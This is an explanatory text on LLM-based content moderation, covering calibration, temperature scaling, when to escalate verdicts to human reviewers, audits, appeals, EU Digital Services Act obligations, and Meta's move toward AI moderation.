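Evaluations should test a defence on all of a forum's comments, because it helps only with disguised toxic comments but can cause false alarms on any harmless comment. Suppose 500 of 10,000 comments are toxic and 50 of those are disguised. A defence that lowers the miss rate on disguised comments by 10 percentage points catches 5 more. If it also raises the false-alarm rate on the 9,500 harmless comments by one percentage point, it adds 95 false alarms, or 19 for each additional toxic comment caught.

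Applying the defence only to comments that show signs of alteration, such as mixed alphabets within a word, can avoid most of the extra false alarms. If 300 of the harmless comments show such signs and the defence wrongly flags an extra 5% of them, it adds 15 false alarms instead of 95. If a comment remains unreadable, the operator can have a person review it, since strange spelling alone is not a reason to remove it.

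## Deciding which verdicts people should review

An operator who can't trust every verdict can send some to a person instead of acting on them automatically, which is called escalation. Coverage is the share of texts that the classifier still decides alone. People can't review everything, so the operator needs to find the verdicts most likely to be wrong, usually by using the classifier's confidence.

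### Three sources of confidence

An operator can measure confidence using the token probabilities or the stated rating described earlier. A third way is to ask the model the same question several times, letting the answers vary, and measure how often they agree. If four out of five answers are "flag", the confidence is 0.8.

Hu compared all three sources on the six general models in Safety-Flag. For each source, Hu sorted the verdicts by confidence, calculated the error rate among the most confident ones at every possible coverage, and averaged those rates. A random order would give roughly the model's overall error rate, so the further the average falls below that rate, the better the source separates right verdicts from wrong ones.

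| Model | Overall error rate | Token probabilities | Stated rating | Five repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.2% | 9.7% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 9.6% | 10.2% | 19.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.6% | 30.5% | 30.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 30.0% | 32.9% | 42.7% |

Token probabilities worked best for all six models. Repeated answers were barely better than a random order, probably because most texts get five identical answers and so tie in confidence. Repeated answers also require five calls per text, so the stated confidence rating is the better substitute when a hosted model doesn't provide token probabilities.

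Asking a model the same question repeatedly helps more if the prompt changes each time. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, had LLMs judge which of two texts people would prefer. They asked each question with five prompts, each containing examples labelled by a different person, and averaged the probabilities. For GPT-4 Turbo, the chance that a right judgment had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 0.64 to 0.72. An operator who has kept each rater's votes could try the same method with toxicity labels.

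### Measuring calibration

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence in its verdicts matches how often they are right. To measure it, the operator groups verdicts by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Suppose 1,000 verdicts fall into three groups.

| Average confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 600 | 528 (88%) | 0.10 |
| 0.85 | 300 | 225 (75%) | 0.10 |
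| 0.60 | 100 | 58 (58%) | 0.02 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts in each group:

0.6 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.092

All six general models in Safety-Flag were overconfident, with calibration errors ranging from 0.126 for Qwen2.5-32B to 0.368 for Llama-3.1-8B. OLMo-2-7B had nearly the lowest error, at 0.127, but missed more than half of the harmful items, so a model can have a low calibration error and still be a poor classifier. OLMo's error was also much higher on harmful items (0.310) than on benign ones (0.063), a difference that can't be seen in the average.

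Even well-calibrated confidence may not help people choose which verdicts to review. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.8 has a calibration error of zero, but because every verdict gets the same score, the scores can't be used to pick out likely errors. In Hu's tests, the stated ratings were better calibrated than the token probabilities for every model, but they were worse at ranking errors.

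Newer models also differ in calibration. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, asked 14 of them to state the probability that each of 56 news comments was toxic. Calibration errors ranged from 0.050 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.189 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The ranking is unreliable with only 56 comments, but the spread suggests that an operator can't assume a recent model is well calibrated.

### Temperature scaling

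Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence by dividing the log-odds of flagging by a single number T:

corrected log-odds = ln(flag probability / (1 − flag probability)) / T

This operation also controls how random a model's answers are, but here the operator applies it only to the reported probabilities. For Gemma-2-9B, Hu found that the best T was about 6.2. A comment with a flag probability of 0.98 has log-odds of 3.89. Dividing that by 6.2 gives 0.63, which corresponds to a corrected probability of 0.65. Similarly, 0.90 becomes 0.59, and 0.30 becomes 0.47.

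Dividing by a positive number never changes a sign, so comments stay on the same side of 0.5 and every verdict at that threshold remains the same. The order of the comments doesn't change either. Gemma makes the same errors and the same comments have the lowest confidence, but a reported confidence of 65% is now closer to how often the verdicts are correct. An operator who uses another threshold has to convert it to keep the same verdicts. For Gemma, a threshold of 0.9 becomes 0.59, and an operator who left it at 0.9 would flag almost nothing.

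Hu chose each model's T on half of the items, measured the result on the other half, and repeated this with 20 random splits. The best values of T ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. Scaling cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, depending on the model. Gemma's error fell from 0.169 to 0.037, while Llama's was still 0.118 after scaling.

These gains depend on choosing T with texts like those the classifier will moderate. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks of chatbot conversations. They chose T on one benchmark, XSTest, and applied it to the rest. For requests to chatbots, the average calibration error of the first Llama Guard fell only from 28.5% to 26.3%, and that of Llama Guard 3 stayed at 16.1%. For chatbots' answers, the error of MD-Judge, the best-calibrated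 guard, rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. They got better results with 100 labelled examples from the same source as the test texts, few enough for most forums to label.

Most of the guards in that study were overconfident, with many verdicts above 90% confidence. Hu still found that guards were better calibrated than general models on the same items. The average calibration error was 0.13 for guards and 0.205 for general models, excluding benchmarks that overlapped with a guard's training data.

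Liu and colleagues also report that WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and a calibration error of 34.9% on jailbreak requests. Most of that calibration error must be underconfidence, meaning that verdicts were right more often than their confidence implied. An F1 that high allows errors on at most about 13% of the requests, and overconfidence can't add more to the calibration error than the share of wrong verdicts. Underconfidence must therefore account for more than 20 of the 35 points. An operator relying on WildGuard's confidence would send people many correct verdicts to check.

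### What review achieves in Safety-Flag

Hu then measured the error rate on the verdicts that remain automatic when people take the least confident ones.

| Model | No review | Least confident 20% reviewed | Least confident 50% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% |
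| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% |

Confidence helped select verdicts for review with every model, since reviewing a random half would leave these error rates unchanged. Gemma's least confident half contains 76% of its errors, but OLMo's contains only 62%, compared with 50% for a random half. After people review the least confident half of OLMo's verdicts, a quarter of the rest are still wrong. Temperature scaling can't improve any of these figures because it doesn't change how the verdicts rank by confidence. To improve them, the operator needs a better model or a better signal of which verdicts are likely to be wrong.

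### Predicting errors with a second model

Combining several signals can produce a better one. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) train a second, much simpler model to predict when the LLM is wrong. Their system works in four steps.

1. The LLM answers a policy question about a text with a single digit: 0 for no, 1 for yes, 2 if the evidence is inconclusive, and 3 if the definition is. It also states a confidence from 0 to 100.
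2. A program calculates several signals from the answer, such as the highest token probability, the gap between the two highest, how widely the probability is spread over the top five tokens, the stated confidence, and whether the LLM answered 2 or 3.
3. The second model, a weighted sum of these signals, estimates the chance that the LLM is right. It learns the weights from texts with reference labels.
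4. The system accepts the verdict if this estimate is above a threshold and otherwise sends it to a person. The team chooses the threshold that gives the lowest total cost of reviews and errors on separate labelled data.

The digits 2 and 3 indicate what kind of help the operator needs. A video with a missing transcript gets a 2 and goes to an experienced reviewer. A remark that the rules don't clearly cover gets a 3 and should go to the people who write the policy, because a reviewer's decision on that one remark won't prevent the same problem next time.

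The team tested the system on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages and on OpenAI's 1,680 labelled English texts, treating each pairing of a text and a harm category as a separate case. They set the cost of a review at 0.64 times the cost of an error, based on reviewers' wages and the business lost through errors. The table gives total costs on the English texts for three of the seven LLMs.

| Model | Accept every verdict | Best single signal | Second model |
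|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | $127 | $132 | $38 |
| GPT-4o | $127 | $74 | $51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | $127 | $122 | $77 |

For GPT-4o-mini, the share of cases sent to people also fell from 37% to 16%. The second model had the lowest cost for all seven LLMs on these texts, but some of its advantage probably comes from the thresholds. A single signal with a well-chosen threshold shouldn't cost more than accepting every verdict, since the operator could send no cases to people. The GPT-4o results also suggest this, because the second model ranked GPT-4o's errors no better than the best single signal did but still cut the cost by almost a third. For GPT-4o-mini, the ranking did improve, and the chance that a right verdict scored higher than a wrong one rose from 0.84 to 0.93.

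On the videos, the second model beat the best single signal for six of the nine LLMs, but for two of the nine it did worse than accepting every verdict. Each test set contained only 45 errors, so small differences mean little.

Removing any group of signals raised the cost, and removing token probabilities usually raised it most. Removing the LLM's stated confidence raised it by roughly 5% to 15%. Asking the LLM to reason step by step made it more confident without improving calibration, so the team didn't use step-by-step reasoning.

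This method needs token probabilities and labelled examples from the service itself. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) addresses a harder case, in which the guard model returns only a verdict and privacy rules stop people from reading the texts. A separate model takes the text and the guard's verdict and predicts whether the verdict is right. The team used 13 datasets, mostly of harmful requests and attacks on chatbots, each time training this model on 12 and testing it on the one left out.

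The three guards were right on 58%, 68% and 69% of these texts on average. GPT-5.4, prompted with ten examples, correctly judged up to 84%, 79% and 83% of their verdicts. Judging whether a yes-or-no verdict is right amounts to classifying the text, because a wrong verdict leaves only one other answer. An operator who is allowed to send texts to GPT-5.4 should therefore check whether it would classify them more accurately than the guard.

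Smaller trained models produced scores for ranking the guards' decisions. With the best of these models, an operator who accepted an error rate of at most 10% could keep 24% to 36% of the decisions. Raising the limit to 15% increased that share to between 38% and 52%. But the scores were poorly calibrated on unfamiliar data, where even the lowest calibration error was above 0.2. They can help an operator choose which decisions to check first, but the operator still needs to measure the error rate.

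### Methods that guarantee an error rate

Operators often pick the lowest confidence threshold at which the accepted verdicts in a labelled sample have an acceptable error rate. The true rate may be higher, because the threshold that looks best in one sample does so partly by chance. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) notes that such thresholds don't generally control the error rate among accepted answers, and lists newer methods that do.

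Jung and colleagues describe one of these. The operator chooses a maximum error rate, say 10%, and how often the method may fail, say one time in ten. A program starts with a very strict threshold, counts the errors among the accepted verdicts in a labelled sample, and calculates an upper bound on the true error rate. This bound is the highest true rate that would still produce so few errors at least one time in ten. With 5 errors among 100 accepted verdicts, the observed rate is 5% and the bound is about 9%, so the threshold passes. The program keeps lowering the threshold and stops before the bound exceeds 10%.

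The team tested this by having LLMs predict which of two summaries people preferred, aiming for 90% agreement with people. It used 500 labelled examples and 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Method | Coverage | Splits that reached 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Accept GPT-4 Turbo's judgments above 0.9 confidence | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Choose the threshold from the observed error rate, GPT-4 Turbo | 57.7% | 47.5% |
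| Choose the threshold from the upper bound, with cheaper models first | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The second and third methods accepted nearly the same share of judgments, but the second missed its target about half the time. The third also saved money by running Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 first and sending on only the pairs they judged with low confidence.

Some related methods give weaker guarantees or serve a different purpose. Conformal risk control, for example, limits the average error over many possible samples, but the error on a particular sample can be higher. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) also lets a model return a set of possible answers, which is of little use for a yes-or-no verdict because the set may contain both.

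All these guarantees assume that the labelled sample and the later texts come from the same source. Jung and colleagues' method still met its target more than 90% of the time when the texts came from chatbots missing from the labelled sample, but that is a milder change than a model update or a surge in disguised comments. The method also assumes that errors become more common as the threshold falls, and it counts the majority label as correct.

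Another problem for a forum is that the guarantee covers only the average error rate over accepted verdicts. If 5% of comments are harmful, a classifier that passed every comment would be wrong 5% of the time and still meet a 10% limit. The operator should set separate limits for flagged and passed comments and, where there are enough labels, for important groups of comments. To show with 90% confidence that fewer than 1% of automatically passed comments are harmful, the operator needs to check a sample of about 230 of them and find none harmful. If any are harmful, the sample needs to be larger.

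### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose that a verdict has a chance e of being wrong. Acting on it costs e × error cost on average, while a perfect reviewer costs the price of one review and leaves no error. Reviewing is cheaper when

e > review cost / error cost

If avoiding one error is worth 20 reviews, people should review a verdict when its chance of being wrong exceeds 5%. Applying this rule requires calibrated probabilities, because ranking verdicts by their risk of error doesn't show which ones exceed 5%.

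On 10,000 texts like those in Safety-Flag, Gemma-2-9B would make 1,730 errors. It would be wrong on 722 (36%) of its 2,000 least confident verdicts, 588 (20%) of the next 3,000, and 420 (8.4%) of the 5,000 most confident. The table gives the total cost of reviews and remaining errors if each error costs 1 and reviewers make no mistakes.

| Verdicts reviewed | Errors left | Review costs 0.64 | Review costs 0.25 | Review costs 0.05 |
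|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,730 | 1,730 | 1,730 | 1,730 |
| Least confident 2,000 | 1,008 | 2,288 | 1,508 | 1,108 |
| Least confident 5,000 | 420 | 3,620 | 1,670 | 670 |
| All 10,000 | 0 | 6,400 | 2,500 | 500 |

At Bachar and colleagues' ratio, a review costs 0.64 times as much as an error. Reviewing the less confident half of the verdicts then costs as much as 3,200 errors and prevents 1,310, so it more than doubles the total cost. If an error costs as much as 20 reviews, reviewing that half costs as much as 250 errors, and the total falls from 1,730 to 670. Reviewing everything would then be cheaper still, because even the more confident half is wrong more than 5% of the time. Selecting by confidence matters most between these two ratios. If an error costs as much as four reviews, the operator should review only the 2,000 least confident verdicts, although reviewing all 5,000 in the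 less confident half would still be slightly better than reviewing none.

At the ratio of 0.64, only verdicts with more than a 64% chance of being wrong would deserve review. But the operator could reverse a yes-or-no verdict that is probably wrong without paying anyone to review it, so review makes sense mainly for inconclusive answers.

Half of the comments in Safety-Flag are harmful, a higher share than on most forums. If 500 of 10,000 comments are harmful and Gemma keeps its average error rates, it flags about 3,050 comments, 2,584 of them acceptable, and misses about 38 harmful ones. In that case, 85% of its flags and 0.5% of its passes are wrong. Reviewing every flag would correct nearly all of the errors, while reviewing many of Gemma's low-confidence passes would waste reviewers' time. Temperature scaling can't capture this difference because it assigns the same chance of error to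 a flag and a pass with the same confidence. The operator should estimate the chance of error separately for flags and passes, using ordinary traffic.

Misses and false alarms may also differ in cost. If p is the calibrated chance that a comment is harmful, the cheaper automatic action costs

min(miss cost × p, false-alarm cost × (1 − p))

and a review is worthwhile when it costs less than that. Suppose that a miss costs 5 and a false alarm 1. For a comment with p = 0.5, flagging is cheaper and has an expected cost of 0.5. For one with p = 0.17, flagging costs 0.83 and passing 0.85, so a review saves more there even though the comment is probably harmless. The comments most worth reviewing are those near the point where the best action changes, which here is 1/6.

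Yadav tested this rule on 142,658 news comments with the same costs, using one of the models that return only scores or choices. Sending people the comments with calibrated probabilities nearest 0.5 did slightly worse than choosing comments at random. The model's uncorrected confidence did about as well as the cost rule, but only because the model was so overconfident that its raw score of 0.5 corresponded to a calibrated probability of 0.24, which happens to be close to 1/6. This match could disappear with other costs or after recalibration.

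### Confident errors

If people review only the verdicts with low confidence, they miss the errors a classifier makes confidently. Even if they reviewed half of Gemma's verdicts this way, 420 errors per 10,000 texts would remain. Model updates, shifts in a model's internal numbers and disguised insults can all add confident errors without warning, because the escalation rate may hardly change.

Random audits are the most dependable remedy. People label a random sample of the texts that the classifier judged alone, regardless of its confidence, without seeing its verdicts. If 400 audited verdicts include 8 errors, the error rate is 2%, with a margin of about 1.4 percentage points. If the next audit of the same size finds a rate of 5%, the increase is just large enough to be convincing, and the operator should escalate more verdicts while looking for the cause. The audited labels can also be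 added to the test set and used to help recalibrate confidence.

Detecting rare misses requires larger samples. If people check 300 automatically passed comments and find nothing harmful, up to about 1% could still be harmful. On a forum that passes 9,000 comments a day, that would be as many as 90. The operator can audit some groups of comments more heavily and reweight the results, as with test sets, but every comment should have some chance of selection. Authors' complaints also reveal some confident false alarms, but they reveal few misses because authors rarely complain when their own comments are passed.

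Audits measure confident errors but correct only those in the sample. The operator can find more by running a different model on the same texts and having people review the disagreements. Suppose the second model contradicts 60% of the 420 errors in Gemma's confident half and 5% of the 4,580 correct verdicts. People would then review 481 texts and find 252 errors, or about one for every two reviews, compared with one in twelve if they chose texts at random. If the second model makes most of the same errors as Gemma and contradicts only 20% of them, people would review 313 texts and find 84 errors. The earlier study of safety judges found many shared errors, so the operator should measure how often the two models make the same errors on labelled texts, and prefer a second model from another developer.

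Another check looks for confident errors that depend on which group a sentence names. *When to Invoke* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that replaces the named group with other groups and calculates how much the toxicity scores vary. If they vary a lot, the LLM assesses the sentence again with instructions to give all versions nearly equal scores. That makes the scores consistent, but they could all be wrong, so sending the sentence to a person seems safer.

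The published trigger also looks far too high. The team's example of bias has scores of 0.88, 0.69 and 0.82 for three groups. Their variance is about 0.006, which adds about 0.01 to a risk score that must reach 0.35. The rest of the score is an average variance across sentences, which is unlikely to make up the difference. An operator using this idea should set the trigger with labelled examples from the forum.

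Some verdicts deserve a person's attention because raters disagree about the comment, even if the verdict is not clearly wrong. Yadav found that the model's confidence was no better than chance at identifying these comments. For example, its confidence was often very high on sarcastic remarks that divided raters. Yadav got better results by asking the model six further questions, such as whether the comment was a threat or an insult, and looking for comments on which many of the answers were uncertain. This raised the chance that a strongly disputed comment ranked above one that was not from 0.46 to 0.75. The same questions scored only 0.52 on hate speech from another platform, so the questions have to fit the kind of disagreement on the forum. They were also little better than chance for reducing costs, so a forum that wants people to settle disputed cases needs a separate queue for them.

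### Reviewers' errors and workload

Reviewers make mistakes too. If they are wrong at a rate h, and their errors cost as much as the classifier's, a review is worthwhile only when

e > review cost / error cost + h

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives break-even thresholds from the same two quantities, the cost of review and the expert's error rate. With an expert error rate of h = 10% and a review cost of 0.05, reviewing one of Gemma's verdicts is worthwhile only if its chance of error exceeds 15%. Reviewing the least confident half would leave 920 errors instead of 420, because the experts would make 500 errors of their own in addition to the 420 in the unreviewed half. The total cost would be 1,170, still well below 1,730. Reviewing the most confident half as well would replace its 420 errors with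 about 500.

Operators should measure reviewers' error rate on the escalated texts, which are often hard for people too. In Jung and colleagues' study, on average, 90% of people agreed with the majority on pairs that the system judged itself, compared with 82% on pairs that it declined to judge. An operator can have two people independently review a sample of escalated comments and let a third settle any disagreements.

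Reviewers' time limits what any of these rules can achieve. If a review takes 30 seconds, 5,000 reviews take about 42 hours, or the full working day of five or six people. A team that can manage only 1,000 a day should first set aside perhaps 100 for audits, then use the rest for the comments with the highest expected harm from a wrong verdict. A fixed confidence threshold doesn't cap the number of reviews. An update that makes the classifier less confident, or a heated news story, can double the queue overnight, and tired reviewers make more mistakes.

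The operator also has to decide whether a comment stays visible while it waits for review. Hiding it means that a harmless comment is wrongly blocked until someone reviews it, while showing it gives a threat time to do harm. A forum could hide suspected threats at once, leave suspected rudeness visible, and set a time limit for each review queue.

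## Handling appeals and correcting wrong decisions

Review before action catches only some errors, so a classifier will still remove some acceptable comments. An appeal is an author's request to reconsider such a decision. The author can also use it to give the operator information the classifier lacked, such as who the author is or what a remark referred to.

### From notice to correction

Suppose a forum's classifier removes a comment because it contains a slur that the author's own community has reclaimed. The author first needs a notice that identifies the comment, the rule and the flagged words, states that software made the decision, and explains how to appeal. The author can then reply that the comment was a greeting to a friend from the same group. A notice that mentions only a breach of community guidelines would leave the author unsure what to explain.

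An LLM can draft the notice, as Kath and colleagues suggest, but giving the rule and the quoted words is safer than giving the model's own explanation, because the author can check the rule and the words.

The author then adds context that the text alone may not show, for example that they belong to the group. The operator usually can't verify this, though the thread or the author's earlier comments may make it plausible. Kath and colleagues describe chatbots that collect this context and summarise it for reviewers. A summary can leave out the detail that matters, so the reviewer should also read the author's own words. An LLM that reads appeals needs the same protection against embedded instructions as one that reads comments.

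Next, the reviewer reads the comment, the thread, the rule and the appeal afresh, and should reach a view before seeing the model's explanation. Software can still help by highlighting passages. In one system that Kath and colleagues review, the LLM was good at finding problematic passages but inconsistent in its final verdicts.

If the appeal succeeds, the operator puts the comment back, cancels any penalty on the account and tells the author. Speed matters because few people will see a comment restored to a busy thread three days late.

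An error that wrongly removed one person's comment has probably removed other people's comments too. Suppose the operator finds 140 removed comments containing the same slur. A reviewer reads 30 of them at random and judges 24 removals wrong, so the other 110 are worth reading as well. Restoring all 140 without reading the rest would bring back comments that used the slur as an attack.

### Who should decide

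Rerunning the same classifier on an appealed comment corrects few errors. The figures given earlier imply that the crowd disagreed with at least 65% of Haiku's flags on Yue's news comments, but a second run would reverse only about 5% of them.

Rerunning a classifier with context from the content's author might change more verdicts than rerunning it without that context. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of appeals decided by the same model, a different model and a person, so the evidence for using a different reviewer is indirect. A different model helps only if it makes different errors, and the safety judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* made many of the same ones. Kath and colleagues cite research in which one LLM argued for removal, another argued against it and a third decided. They report better decisions on ambiguous content but give no figures.

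Human reviewers also make mistakes, but they can ask a colleague, look up a local expression or notice that a rule makes no sense in a particular case. They also need the power to act on what they find. In *What else do we need to consider if Article 22 applies?*, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) advises that whoever reviews a significant automated decision should be suitably qualified and authorised to change it.

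A forum with few reviewers could let a second model from another developer grant appeals but never reject them. Some toxic comments would be restored, but a person would read every appeal before it was rejected.

### What the reversal rate measures

Suppose a forum removes 1,000 comments, 200 of them wrongly. Users appeal 10% of the wrong removals and 2% of the 800 correct ones, which makes 20 + 16 = 36 appeals. Reviewers reverse the 20 wrong removals that were appealed and uphold the other 16 decisions. The reversal rate among appeals is 20 / 36 = 56%, and reversals make up 2% of all removals, but the true error rate is 20%.

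Neither of the first two figures is a good estimate of the third, and they don't reliably show whether a forum is improving. The table changes one feature of the example at a time.

| | Wrong removals per 1,000 | Appeals | Reversals | Reversal rate | Reversals / removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forum | 200 | 36 | 20 | 56% | 2% |
| Easier appeal form | 200 | 120 | 40 | 33% | 4% |
| Better classifier | 100 | 28 | 10 | 36% | 1% |
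| Careless reviewers | 200 | 36 | 10 | 28% | 1% |

With the easier form, authors appeal 20% of wrong removals and 10% of correct ones. The forum corrects twice as many errors, but its reversal rate falls. The forum makes 10 reversals both when the better classifier halves its errors and when the careless reviewers miss half of the errors that authors appeal. It could distinguish these two cases only by auditing a random sample of removals.

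Authors rarely contest a decision to leave their own comments up, so a forum will find the toxic comments its classifier missed only if people who report a comment can appeal when the forum takes no action. This matters most where the classifier also handles reports, because it will usually pass a comment it has passed before. The appeal may then be the first time a human moderator reads the comment.

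Nobody reports some of the toxic posts that a classifier misses. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, describes posts that use a juice-box emoji to refer to Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". Readers have no reason to report such a post if they don't know the code or if they use it themselves.

### Meta's published figures

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes counts of appealed and restored content. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* explains that restored content includes posts the company put back after finding a mistake itself or after circumstances changed. Dividing restored posts by appealed ones therefore doesn't give the share of appeals that succeeded. Both counts also depend on how much Meta removes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that the company took action on less content in many policy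 areas and that appeals and restorations fell too. Both counts could have fallen even if the share of wrong removals had stayed the same.

Precision measured over all removals, whether or not anyone appealed, is more useful. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, and concluded that about one removal in ten was wrong. Meta also expressed the errors as less than 0.1% of everything posted, a much smaller percentage because it includes the more than 99% of posts that Meta never removed. For every 100 billion posts, 0.1% would be 100 million wrong removals.

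Both figures cover all of Meta's rules together, so the error rate for hate or harassment could be higher or lower. The average can also hide short failures. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in late 2025.

Such figures also depend on the reference labels. The measured prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose in the third quarter of 2025, and Meta attributed the rise largely to new reviewer training and workflows, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples. In March 2026, Meta said it was starting to use AI to help measure prevalence. If those tools make the same errors as the models that moderate posts, those errors will not appear in the published figures.

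### Duties under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services, makes several of these steps compulsory. Article 17 of the text from the Council of the European Union requires a provider that removes, hides or demotes a user's content to send the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The provider must explain the facts behind the decision, which law or rule the content broke and why, and how the user can contest the decision. It must also disclose whether automation helped to detect the content or decide the case. The provider does not have to send a statement if it has no contact details for the user.

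Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain, electronically and free of charge. People who report content can also complain, including about a decision to leave it up. However, the Act's rules on reporting cover illegal content, and the text is less explicit about someone who reports a comment that only breaks a forum's rules. An operator who wants to learn about missed violations should accept those appeals anyway.

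The platform must send a reasoned answer and, if the complaint gives sufficient grounds, reverse its decision without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise these decisions, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means. An article on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that people may supervise the complaint system as a whole without examining every complaint, because a passage in the Act's introduction applies human review to complaint-handling "systems". But Article 20 itself applies the rule to decisions on complaints, which favours a stricter reading. On either reading, a platform can't leave appeals entirely to a second LLM, and even automatic restorations would need supervision.

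Under Article 21, a user can take the dispute to a certified independent body free or for a nominal fee. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and if the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees. The decision doesn't bind either side, so a platform can lose and still refuse to restore the comment. The user can also go to court.

Article 15 requires a public report at least once a year on the number of complaints, the reasons for them, their outcomes, the median decision time and the number of reversals. The report must also include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools. The Act doesn't define how to calculate that rate, although the European Commission may prescribe templates. In the earlier example, an operator would report 2% if it counted reversals as a share of removals, but about 20% if it audited a random sample.

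Micro and small businesses are exempt from Articles 15, 20 and 21 unless they run a very large platform, but they still have to give reasons. After a warning, platforms covered by the complaint rules must temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones.

### Meta's move to LLM moderation

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It promised to deploy the systems only once they consistently outperformed its existing methods. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes the new tools as built on LLMs. In an early test, one system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the company's review teams and reduced the error rate by more than 60%.

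According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), users can still appeal, and people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Neither announcement promises the same for appeals against the removal of a single post. An AI assistant helps users see why a post was removed and track their appeal.

heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* cites a Financial Times report that LLMs have replaced half of all human review requests at Meta. By the end of 2026, AI would handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content. The shift should save Meta billions a year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which cites the same report. Meta disputes the cost argument and points to quality.

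In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the company's moderation systems often miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that should have stayed up. They also described teams cut to a half or two thirds of their former size (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). The employees said users now find it harder to get a wrong decision fixed, even if they know someone at the company. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10% more violations.

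Both accounts could be true. Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If Meta's percentages refer to wrong and correct removals, the AI would remove 87 posts wrongly and 990 correctly, so about one removal in twelve would still be wrong. Results could also get worse for some users while the average improves. If 80 of the human mistakes affected posts in English and 20 affected posts in other languages, the AI might make 57 mistakes in English and 30 in other languages, which would reduce total mistakes by 13% but increase those in other languages by half.

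The employees' accounts can't show how common wrong removals are. Meta's reply has no breakdown by language or rule. A low error rate in tests is also not evidence that people can get the remaining errors fixed.

### The Oversight Board and EFF

The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions independently, asked for more evidence as soon as Meta announced the change. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the prospect of fewer wrong removals and better explanations, but warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They called for regular audits of actual performance and urged Meta to publish test results for different cultures and conflict zones.

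On 1 October the Oversight Board began research for guidance to the whole industry. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) invites evidence on when to send cases to people, how to explain LLM decisions and appeals to users, and how to test and audit the systems. The Board has early, confidential access to Meta's system, but its announcement contains no findings yet. CyberWell sent its examples of coded language to the inquiry, along with a complaint that platforms enforce their rules inconsistently against accounts with many followers.

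In July 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, made eight recommendations in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026). One is that users should be able to add context and have human moderators decide their appeals promptly. EFF also recommends that automation help moderators without replacing them, and that companies disclose its use and audit it for bias. It asks lawmakers not to pass laws that in effect force platforms to automate moderation.

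EFF bases part of its case on leaked Meta documents. According to them, software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time, which probably means that 77% of the deletions were wrong. That software predates Meta's new systems, so the figure is a reason to test the new systems in Arabic but doesn't show how they perform. EFF also accepts that automation can spare moderators from viewing horrific material.

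### Legitimacy and cost

The demand for human appeals rests on the view that a moderation system can be accurate and still treat people unfairly. Kath and colleagues summarise a 2025 argument by Huang that legitimacy matters more than accuracy, particularly in hard cases. When suitable raters disagree about a comment, no decision can match all their ratings, so a high accuracy score gives the comment's author little reason to accept the outcome. A clear explanation and a real chance to reply give the author more reason to accept it, even if the comment stays down. Huang accepts fast automated decisions for easy cases.

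One objection to relying on appeals is that they help few people. In the example of 1,000 removals, appeals restore 20 comments. A classifier that made 13% fewer wrong removals would spare 26 authors, including some who would never have appealed. Human review also takes a lot of labour. If a platform removes a billion posts in a quarter and gets appeals at the same rate as the forum, it has 36 million appeals to decide. At five minutes each, that is 3 million hours, or full-time work for almost 5,800 people that quarter.

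This reply is much weaker for an ordinary forum. With 5,000 removals a day, the same appeal rate produces 180 appeals, which two people can handle in a working day. Even a very large platform can both offer appeals and improve its classifier, because fewer wrong removals should also mean fewer appeals.

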